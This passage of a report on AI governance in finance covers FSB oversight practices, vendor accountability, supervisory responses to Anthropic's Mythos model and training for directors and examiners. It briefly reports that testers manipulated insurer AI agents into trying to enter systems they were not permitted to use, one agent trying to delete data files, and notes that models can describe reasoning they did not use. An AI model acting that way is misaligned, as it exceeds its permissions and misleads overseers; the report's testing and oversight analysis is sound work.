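The FSB was working on the same problem internationally. It published draft practices for firms on 10 June 2026, gave the public six weeks to comment and issued the final version on 15 October. The twelve practices, listed in DIGIT's trade news report *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), are voluntary. Four apply to the whole firm. Under these, leaders should fit AI to the firm's strategy, assign clear responsibilities, bring AI into existing risk management and keep revising these arrangements as the technology changes. The other eight apply to individual systems and cover risk assessment, the choice of model, data, explainability, testing, human oversight, security and outside suppliers.

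The advice on human oversight is the most concrete. The FSB's draft describes several arrangements. A person might approve every decision, as with health insurance claims, or step in only when the model reports low confidence. With a highly autonomous agent, a person might set the limits and have a switch that either stops the agent or returns its work to staff in stages. The draft also suggests that the people who monitor a system should not be the ones who built it, and that firms should investigate reviewers who approve everything.

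That last check takes little effort, and simple arithmetic supports it. If a loan model is wrong 5% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that 300 decisions in a row contain no error is about one in five million, so an officer who approved all 300 almost certainly let some mistakes through. The check cannot show that an officer reviews decisions well, though, because one who overrode 15 of the 300 may have picked the wrong 15.

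The FSB dropped a suggestion from its draft that, as agents multiply, firms should adapt their human resources processes and treat agents as "synthetic employees". BPI and IIB report that some banks already give each agent its own identity, with permissions and performance monitoring, much as they do for a human user. GFMA objected to the label and asked the FSB to concentrate on whether firms can trace what an agent did and who is accountable for it. According to CNA, the FSB warns in the final version that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

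An employee asked to clear a backlog of claims knows without being told that deleting the files is not acceptable. DIGIT reports that testers at a large life insurer in the FSB's case studies found they could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files.

The FSB also strengthened its advice on human approval. The draft already mentioned checkpoints for high-risk actions and a second approval for payments above a certain value. The final version adds risk-based triggers for approval and describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses.

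The trade bodies had argued for the opposite. In its *Response to Consultation*, the Institute of International Finance (IIF), which represents financial firms around the world, asked the FSB to rename the practice "human accountability and effective oversight". It argued that software may eventually monitor better than people when long periods pass without anything happening. In the IIF's 2026 survey, 81% of firms already used AI to help govern their AI models. BPI and IIB add that AI monitors have sometimes been more accurate than people, but they give no figures.

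The argument about long quiet periods is plausible, but it applies better to a monitor watching for known faults than to one that has to recognise a new kind of mistake. The FSB kept the term "human oversight" but allowed firms to adjust how much of it they use.

The FSB (2026) published more than 120 replies to the draft. Most came from banks, insurers, exchanges, trade bodies, consultants and small software companies, and a few came from campaigners for stricter regulation such as Finance Watch and Better Markets. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft, although banks rent many of their models from companies like these. The information about these vendors in the published replies therefore comes mainly from their customers. The developers may have given their views privately, because respondents could ask the FSB not to publish a reply and the FSB had consulted technology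 vendors before it wrote the draft.

### Who answers for a vendor's model

Under the FSB's draft, a firm remains accountable for its AI even when another company built the model and another machine monitors it. The FCA has also told British firms that they are responsible for the AI systems they buy as well as those they develop, and for the outputs of both, according to a law firm's summary, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

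The IIF replies that financial firms "cannot and should not be solely responsible" for risks deep in the supply chain, and it has some evidence that outside models are hard to check. In its 2025 survey, 58% of firms required the same validation for outside models as for their own, but they often checked the outside models less thoroughly. In 2026 more than half still could not validate the two equally. Most firms reported restricted access to the vendor's engineering details and training data, and little insight into its updates. Most also said they could not test the model's performance independently, which is surprising because a bank can usually run its own cases through a model it rents. They may mean that they cannot reproduce the vendor's published results, or that their staff don't have time to check the model's answers.

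Vendors also add AI to products that firms already use, sometimes without telling them. The FSB describes banks that read vendors' release notes to catch new AI features before staff start using them. It advises firms to secure information and audit rights in their contracts, but GFMA doubts that many firms have the bargaining power to do this.

Where a vendor will not provide enough information, the FSB recommends extra testing before launch, closer human oversight, and limiting the model to unimportant tasks at first. If that does not bring the risk within the firm's limits, the firm may decide not to use the model. This option is a customer's strongest source of bargaining power, but it weakens once the firm depends on the model. The FSB's draft mentions continuing a service manually if a vendor fails. The IIF objects that firms lack the spare staff to replace high-volume automation and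 in practice plan to switch to another provider. GFMA adds that vendors' safety controls and audit logs often work only with their own models. A bank that switches would then have to rebuild much of its monitoring while it still knows little about the new model.

Part of the dispute comes from treating two duties as one. A bank can owe its customer a fair decision no matter who built the model, while the vendor owes the bank the information it needs to check the model. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 separates these duties, as BPI and IIB explain. Companies that develop software for important decisions about people will have to tell the firms that use it about the kinds of training data, the known limitations and any material changes. Those firms will have to notify consumers, let them correct their data and give them a way to ask for human review.

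Even with better information, firms would still have to test AI models, but they could share the work. Suppose 50 insurers use the same model and each marks 300 test answers at five minutes apiece. Together they spend 1,250 hours, much of it on the same questions. If one independent auditor did the common part, each insurer could spend its time on cases specific to its own customers. The FSB's draft mentions such pooled audits, though only as an option.

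A supervisor could also inspect the vendor, but few have the power to do so. British supervisors have it but were still waiting to use it in April 2026. The FCA is calling on AI providers to use clear disclaimers about the limits of the financial information their models give.

The trade bodies' preferred approach, "shared responsibility", therefore carries its own risk. It should improve control if it makes the vendor answer for what only the vendor can know. But if it only reduces what the bank answers for, part of the responsibility passes to a company that no financial supervisor examines, and nobody may have to put things right for a customer who was wrongly refused.

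### Clear rules and rules that last

Firms and authorities agree that detailed rules for AI will soon be out of date. GFMA warned the FSB that rigid, technology-specific expectations "would quickly become obsolete". The OCC plans to update its framework regularly, the FCA plans to do the same with its examples, and the FSB will revise its practices as necessary, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026).

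The firms also want certainty, which is hard to combine with flexibility. GFMA wants regulators to work out with the industry whether the record of an agent's reasoning counts as an explanation. A bank needs to know before it builds the agent, because it may have to abandon the system if the record doesn't count. Supervisors would be unwise to accept the stated reasoning as proof of why an agent acted, because models can describe steps they did not use. But an examiner can check the log of the agent's actions against the bank's other records. The log can show which database the agent opened, which tool it called and how much money it sent.

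The trade bodies' complaints are also in tension with each other. BPI says some of its members have dealt with examiners who may not appreciate the benefits and risks of AI, and that this makes banks hesitant. It also wants guidance that leaves room for judgement, but the less an authority writes down, the more depends on the individual examiner. A checklist would at least protect banks from inexperienced examiners and help those examiners resist persuasive banks. Supervisors could reduce the differences between examiners by testing models with a common tool, as the Bank for International Settlements hopes to do with project Noor, although Noor's explanation methods have the same weaknesses as banks' own.

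International banks face several sets of advice at once. Within about a month in the autumn of 2026, the FSB finished its practices, Hong Kong introduced its "ART" framework for AI in banking, the FCA published its examples and the OCC issued its framework. GFMA complained in July that authorities define even basic terms differently, sometimes within one region. The OCC's switch to the term "super intelligence" has probably added to the inconsistency.

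In the European Union, the overlap affects individual loan models, which fall under both the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and the banking supervisors' own rules. GFMA notes that in March 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, called for the Act to exclude linear models such as the old scorecard from the high-risk category because people can interpret them directly. Without an exclusion, a bank that keeps its simple scorecard could face the same requirements as a bank that buys a neural network, which would remove one reason to keep the scorecard.

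British authorities have relied more on examples and joint testing. After the Treasury Committee criticised them, the FCA promised in March 2026 to publish cases of good and poor practice. It surveyed firms in the spring and published 20 short case studies in October, which create no new requirements. Its AI Lab also runs AI Live Testing and a "Supercharged Sandbox", where the FCA can see what firms are building before the systems reach many customers. The Bank of England works with industry through its consortium.

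The FCA's board commissioned the Mills Review, a study of how AI will affect retail finance. The FCA is building six of the review's seven priority recommendations into its current work, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. It declined the seventh, a public AI service to help people manage their money, and will extend its existing work on helping investors spot scams.

Examples can be updated quickly, and managers can follow them more easily than principles. They help less when a firm's case resembles none of them, or when a firm does not want to follow them. Authorities could keep rules both clear and durable by making strict rules only about things that will not go out of date. For example, they could require a bank to be able to stop any agent that makes payments, to know how long that takes and to be able to serve customers in the meantime. That rule would have made sense for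 the trading algorithms of 2012 and will probably make sense for whatever follows today's agents, whereas a rule that names a testing technique may be useless in two years.

### Anthropic's Mythos model

Firms and supervisors had to respond much faster in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws, including previously undetected ones in widely used systems. Anthropic gave these organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

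Supervisors had to judge whether banks could withstand attacks from models that many banks could not try. Khaleej Times reports that European banks and regulators were frustrated by their limited access to Mythos and worried that American banks would be first to test later models too. Examiners can normally demand whatever a bank holds, but a private company in another country decided who had access to Mythos, and European examiners could not demand it from banks that did not have it.

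In the United States, an executive order of 2 June told the Treasury to set up a voluntary clearinghouse within 30 days, where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would coordinate their searches for flaws and decide which to repair first. In July the ECB gave banks until the end of October to produce plans against AI-enabled attacks, including better backup and recovery. Euro area banks also had to map their use of AI and make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. British supervisors urged the largest banks to examine recovery systems that are entirely separate from their main technology, but preferred cooperation to new requirements.

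The FSB published its draft in the middle of this. Orrick (2026), a law firm, points out that the draft was not designed to address the most advanced models, though some of its practices would help. Ho Hern Shin, the Singaporean official who led the work, acknowledged in an FSB (2026) press release how quickly such models were developing. Four months from draft to final text is reasonable for advice on governance, but too slow for responding to a sudden change in what attackers can do.

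The trade bodies accepted the danger but disagreed with regulators about where to spend money. GFMA argued that planning for extreme attacks was drawing attention away from ordinary protections, such as fixing known flaws and controlling who can log in, and that many of the recovery systems regulators were discussing were not ready for large firms. The IIF made a similar point. A bank deciding for itself would probably agree, since it will suffer many small attacks and perhaps never a catastrophic one. Supervisors also have to consider the harm a catastrophic attack would do to other banks and customers, so they have good reason to want more recovery capacity than a bank would choose.

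The two sides also differ over how much firms should reveal. The FSB wants firms to share information about incidents and near-misses. The IIF warns that a duty to report unrepaired flaws could create a central list of banks' weaknesses, which would be valuable to a thief. This is a serious objection to storing the details in one place. A supervisor could still collect counts of serious flaws and the time banks take to repair them, which would help it compare banks without recording what the flaws are.

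Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that by October supervisors thought British banks were finding and repairing flaws well, though some firms still had significant gaps. That is encouraging for six months' work. But no bank gains from being hacked, so the banks and their supervisors wanted the same result. By contrast, the German banks gained from low estimates of loan risk, and a lender may gain from a model that approves too many loans. Cooperation against hackers is therefore weak evidence that banks would be as open about such a model.

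### Whether any of this has improved supervision

No published study seems to measure whether any of these guides or forums helped supervisors find more faults, or find them sooner. The evidence is mostly about the documents and meetings themselves. The consultation improved the FSB's text, as the final version no longer compares agents with employees and is clearer about when a person must approve an action. Nobody has yet shown that banks changed their agents as a result. Many of the replies were favourable, including one from UK Finance (2026), the British banks' trade body, but firms have little reason to resist non-binding advice.

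The FSB's case studies cannot settle the question either, because they rely on what firms reported about their own projects. The consultancy RGP's *Response to Consultation* criticizes the draft for supporting the benefits of AI with detailed cases while covering the risks in general bullet points. A manager could learn from the draft how a successful project went, but very little about how one failed. Trade bodies asked for more case studies too, mostly of useful applications, although GFMA also suggested one on how to retire a system. Supervisors would probably learn more from an account of a firm that had to withdraw a language model quickly than from another account of an assistant that saves time.

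The FCA could test its own schemes fairly easily. If more firms apply for AI Live Testing than it can take, it could choose among suitable applicants by lottery, then compare complaints, withdrawn systems and serious faults between the firms it admitted and those it didn't over the next two years. At present, a good record would prove little because firms volunteer to join. The ECB could ask banks to carry out the shutdowns and restarts they have planned for, and record how long these take each year, because submitting a plan on time doesn't show that a bank can carry it out.

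The United States may offer a natural comparison because the OCC issued its framework alone. With the Federal Reserve's confidential records of operational losses, researchers could compare banking groups that use similar AI but operate mainly through national banks or mainly through banks the OCC does not supervise. If the framework works, losses linked to AI agents should grow more slowly after November 2026 in the groups that rely on national banks. The comparison would no longer work if the other authorities adopted the same framework soon afterwards, although that would be better for banks and their examiners.

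## Training managers and supervisors

Examiners can apply the OCC's framework only if they can tell a thorough test from a superficial one, and directors can follow the FSB's practices only if they can question what the head of lending tells them. Authorities usually try to develop these skills through training. Their rules are fairly clear about who should attend, but much vaguer about what attendees should be able to do afterwards.

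### What the rules demand

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that develop or use AI to address their staff's "AI literacy", which it defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks. The original text, on the European Commission's *Article 4* page, required companies to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this requirement in July. Companies must now take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any individual a specific level.

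Suppose a loan officer watches an hour of video about AI and still believes that a score of 60 means a 60% chance of repayment. Under the old text, an authority could have asked whether the officer was sufficiently AI-literate. Under the new text, the bank can probably defend itself by showing that it provided the video.

Germany's federal network agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI literacy* that the Act prescribes no standard course or certificate, and that authorities do not routinely check a company's measures in advance. The agency still recommends keeping records of what each course covered, how long it lasted and who took part, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a company's duty of care, especially if someone suffers harm. It also advises companies to check whether their courses met their aims.

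The Act is stricter about high-risk systems such as credit scoring. Lenders will have to assign human oversight of these systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the July amendments postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, so the rule most relevant to a loan officer will apply later than planned.

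Directors of EU financial firms also have a training duty under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law on the reliability and security of firms' technology. They must keep up "sufficient knowledge and skills to understand and assess" technology risk, partly through regular training that matches the risk, according to the text in Advisera's *Article 5*. This is more demanding than the AI Act because it specifies who must have the knowledge and requires that knowledge to be sufficient. *DORA 250*, an answer from the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, confirms that the law also makes digital resilience training compulsory for staff.

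DORA mostly concerns breakdowns, attacks and dependence on suppliers, so it should help a board ask how the bank would cope if its model vendor failed. But a loan model can run for a year without interruption while misjudging self-employed applicants, and a director trained only on outages and hacking would have no particular reason to look for such errors.

EU supervisors assess whether a bank's directors have the knowledge, skills and experience for the job, both individually and as a group. In February 2026 the EU's banking authority (EBA, 2026) and its counterpart for securities markets began consulting on revised guidelines for these fitness tests. Under the draft, a board's collective competence would explicitly include overseeing AI systems, according to *ESMA and the EBA consult on draft suitability Guidelines under CRD6*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. PwC Legal adds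 that directors' training would have to cover the AI their own firm uses. New directors would receive their induction within a month and complete it within six months.

Tying the training to the firm's own AI is a good idea. A director of a bank that rents a language model to draft credit proposals would learn what that system gets wrong, which is more useful than learning the history of neural networks. The test may still be easy to pass. Germany's supervisor, for example, has rejected very few candidates. The EBA is drafting standards for the documents that large institutions must submit, and a certificate from a master class will look good among them.

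The FSB's draft gives the most detail on what training should cover. It suggests that all staff learn to recognise automation errors and their own over-reliance, while validators and auditors study model drift, instability and gaps in explanations. Directors would learn to identify AI risks and make decisions about them. The FSB also wants firms to include incidents, near misses and validation findings in their courses. This is probably its best suggestion, because a bank's own near miss shows staff an error that its controls almost failed to catch. But the practices are voluntary, so a firm can adopt the general course for all staff and ignore the rest.

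### What the courses are for

According to the FSB's draft, some large international groups have sent directors and senior managers to master classes they developed with universities and management consultants. Their staff attend "bootcamps" meant to produce people who both know the business and can develop AI. The FSB does not say how many hours these courses take or how many people have completed them.

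The master classes aim to build the "transformative mindset" needed to redesign the company around AI, and the groups track their progress with measures such as productivity and cost. This may be good business strategy, but it prepares directors to approve AI projects rather than to stop them. Management consultants often sell such projects, so a board that learns about AI from them has a similar problem to the Australian boards that relied on vendors' presentations.

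The Financial Stability Institute runs meetings and online courses for supervisors, and the Toronto Centre, a Canadian non-profit organisation, trains supervisors mainly from poorer countries. The Toronto Centre's teaching note *Supervisory Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2022) explains in about 25 pages how models learn, how lenders and insurers use them, and what can go wrong. It warns, for example, that machine-learning models may be less useful when applicants' data fall outside the range on which the model was trained, and that they do worse when inputs are highly correlated or contain extreme values. An examiner who knew this could usefully ask a bank which of this year's loan applicants are unlike anyone in its model's training data.

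Other parts of the note have aged quickly. It appeared in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT, and the chatbots it describes mostly answer customers' questions about accounts and products. It reported that only a small number of emerging and developing economies were using AI in finance, but the Cambridge survey suggests this is no longer true. The explanation of correlated inputs is still sound. A course built on general principles of testing should therefore last longer than one built around current products, though examiners need some training in both.

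Singapore's monetary authority has tried to involve firms in writing the material. Its Project MindForge, which began in 2023, brought together banks, technology companies and consultants, and produced a toolkit for managing AI risk in March 2026. The banks that helped to write the toolkit probably find it practical, but they also had some influence over how demanding it is.

### Why more suspicion is not enough

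Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of effective oversight, each harder than the last. People can take over when an AI system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that together they outperform either alone. Each level needs a different kind of training. To take over, staff must still be able to do the job themselves, and workforce deskilling is one of the risks in the FSB's final report, according to DIGIT. An insurer could have its underwriters process some cases by hand every month, since lectures on neural networks would not maintain that ability.

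Working well with the system also means leaving its correct outputs alone, and training can easily make this worse. Take the earlier loan officer, whose model was wrong 5% of the time and whose review left 6.75% of decisions wrong. Suppose a course on the dangers of AI makes the officer warier, so that the catch rate rises from 60% to 80% but the spoiling rate also rises, from 5% to 8%. The total is now:

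0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.08 = 8.6%

The officer now catches many more of the AI's errors but makes worse decisions overall. Because the AI's correct decisions outnumber its wrong ones by 19 to 1, a gain of 20 percentage points in the catch rate improves overall accuracy only if the share of correct decisions the officer overturns rises by less than about one point. If wrong approvals cost more than wrong refusals, more caution can be justified. The course would have looked successful on a test that included only the AI's errors.

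### Experiments with training

Several experiments outside finance have tested lessons and routines of this kind. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, Chiang and Yin (2022) randomly gave members of the public different tutorials, or none, before they made decisions with a model's help. Some tutorials covered machine learning in general, and others covered the specific model. People who were already good at the task relied less on the model's bad advice after a tutorial about that model. The tutorials did not change how much people who were bad at the task relied on the model.

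This supports the European draft's emphasis on the firm's own AI and suggests that a short course helps people use knowledge they already have. An experienced underwriter might therefore gain more from an afternoon of training on a loan model than a technologist with no lending experience. But the participants were not professionals, so this is only a reasonable guess.

Practice with planted errors has some support too. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated process control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced the aid failing during training later checked its advice more carefully, though not always completely. The experiment was very small, and its participants could check each diagnosis against the system's readings, while a loan officer often has no such readings.

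Managers can also change the review routine instead of training staff. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by having them decide before they saw it. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others. A bank that chose its review screens by staff satisfaction would probably choose ones that do less to reduce over-reliance.

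However, deciding before seeing the advice can make people reject good advice as well as bad. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi, Lungren and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer to do the task. So the routine seems to have made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad, which by the arithmetic above can easily do harm when the AI is usually right. The routine makes more sense where the AI is often wrong or an error would be very expensive.

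The nearest evidence from finance is the field experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which loan officers became more accurate when their managers encouraged them to question an AI's recommendations. None of these studies tested directors or examiners, and neither did the experiments with finance staff, so it is unclear how well the results carry over. A director has to notice that one line in a report looks odd, then decide whether to spend the board's time on it.

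### A trial for boards and examiners

Researchers could test directors with a simulated board pack covering, say, six AI systems. In one version, the loan model has begun to make more errors on self-employed applicants. If they make up 10% of applicants and their error rate rises from 5% to 20%, the overall rate rises only from 5% to 6.5%. The pack would show the overall rate on the first page and the breakdown by group on a later page. In the other version, nothing is wrong, but one harmless figure looks odd. Every director would read both versions in random order, with different systems in each. Researchers would count how many directors found the fault and how many raised a false alarm, and record what each proposed to do.

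Half of the boards would first take a course on their own bank's AI, with practice on planted faults and feedback on what they missed. The other half would take an ordinary course of the same length. The researchers should randomly assign whole boards rather than individual directors, because directors on the same board talk to each other.

The trial would not have to be very large. If 40% of directors find the fault after the ordinary course and 60% find it after the new one, a standard calculation gives about 97 directors in each group. Directors on the same board tend to resemble one another, so each extra one adds less information. With ten directors to a board and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, each group needs about 184 directors, or 19 boards. It would be harder to get 38 boards to take a test they might fail, though a supervisor could promise not to see individual scores.

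The same method suits examiners even better, since an authority can schedule them. Each examiner would read a validation file from an invented bank, with some serious gaps and some harmless peculiarities, and write down what they would demand of the bank. Authorities that cannot train everyone at once could choose the first group at random and test both groups before the second one starts. Small authorities would have to pool their staff, perhaps through the Financial Stability Institute. Repeating the test a year later, with a kind of system that did not exist at the time of the course, would show whether the skill lasts.

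### Whether a director can understand a foundation model

Sceptics object that no course can make a director understand a foundation model. They are right if understanding means knowing how the model produces an answer, since even its developers can trace this only partially. A two-day course that promised to teach this would probably leave directors overconfident, like the participants in the FCA's experiment who saw fuller explanations.

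But a director has to decide whether the bank should use the system and when it should stop, and those decisions need less training. For example, one commercial bank in the FSB's case studies uses an assistant to extract figures from small firms' accounts. Suppose the assistant gets 20% of the figures wrong, and staff check 100 of them each week against the original documents. The board could require the bank to suspend the assistant if 30 or more are wrong. If the error rate stays at 20%, chance alone will trigger a suspension in about 1% of weeks, or roughly once every 20 months. If the error rate doubles to 40%, for example after a vendor update, the rule will trigger a suspension in the first week more than 98% of the time.

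A director can learn in an hour to follow this method and to debate where the limit should be set. A limit of 25 would catch smaller changes but cause many more false alarms, and weighing one against the other is a business decision that requires no knowledge of how the model works. The method works only if someone can check the answers within days, so it doesn't help with loans that take years to default. It also fails if the vendor picks the sample.

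A looser form of training teaches directors which questions to ask, but they may not be able to judge the answers. Anyone can answer a question such as "Are we comfortable with the model's fairness?" with reassurance. It is better to ask for the date the bank last ran a critical service without the model, and how long customers waited, because directors can easily tell when the reply is vague.

Another answer is to hire specialists. In 2024 the ECB told banks that at least one non-executive director should have recent practical expertise in technology and security risks, and suggested that five years would be adequate, according to Skadden's *ECB Mandates Board Expertise in Addressing ICT and Security Risks* (2024). It still expected all directors to train at least once a year, which is sensible because a board with one expert may defer to that person. The standard is hard to apply to generative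 AI. ChatGPT is only four years old, so at the end of 2026 almost nobody has spent five years using such systems in a bank. An expert in network security may be little better than a former banker at judging whether a language model's credit proposals are sound.

Specialists are probably more valuable in validation and internal audit, where APRA found the skills missing, than on the board. One good validator who can test the model and report directly to the directors gives them a source of information other than the vendor and the business unit that wants the system, which training cannot do. The directors then need enough knowledge to understand the report and enough independence to act on it.

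The remaining option is for a firm to limit AI to uses its managers can control. Some firms in the FSB's draft do a mild version of this, letting staff use only specified tools on prescribed platforms while teaching them to use those tools well in their existing jobs. Limits reduce how much everyone has to learn. For example, a director does not need a course on how agents decide to send payments if the firm's agents cannot send them. Examiners can also check limits quickly.

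Limits also have drawbacks. The FSB points out that a firm that avoids AI may become worse at managing some risks, such as fraud. A bank with an inexperienced board might forbid a useful fraud model while allowing a chatbot that gives customers bad advice, so boards need some training to set limits well. Limits also apply only to systems the firm knows it has. A small lender with one validator might sensibly approve only as many important AI systems as that person can test properly each year, and make any new one wait until there is time.
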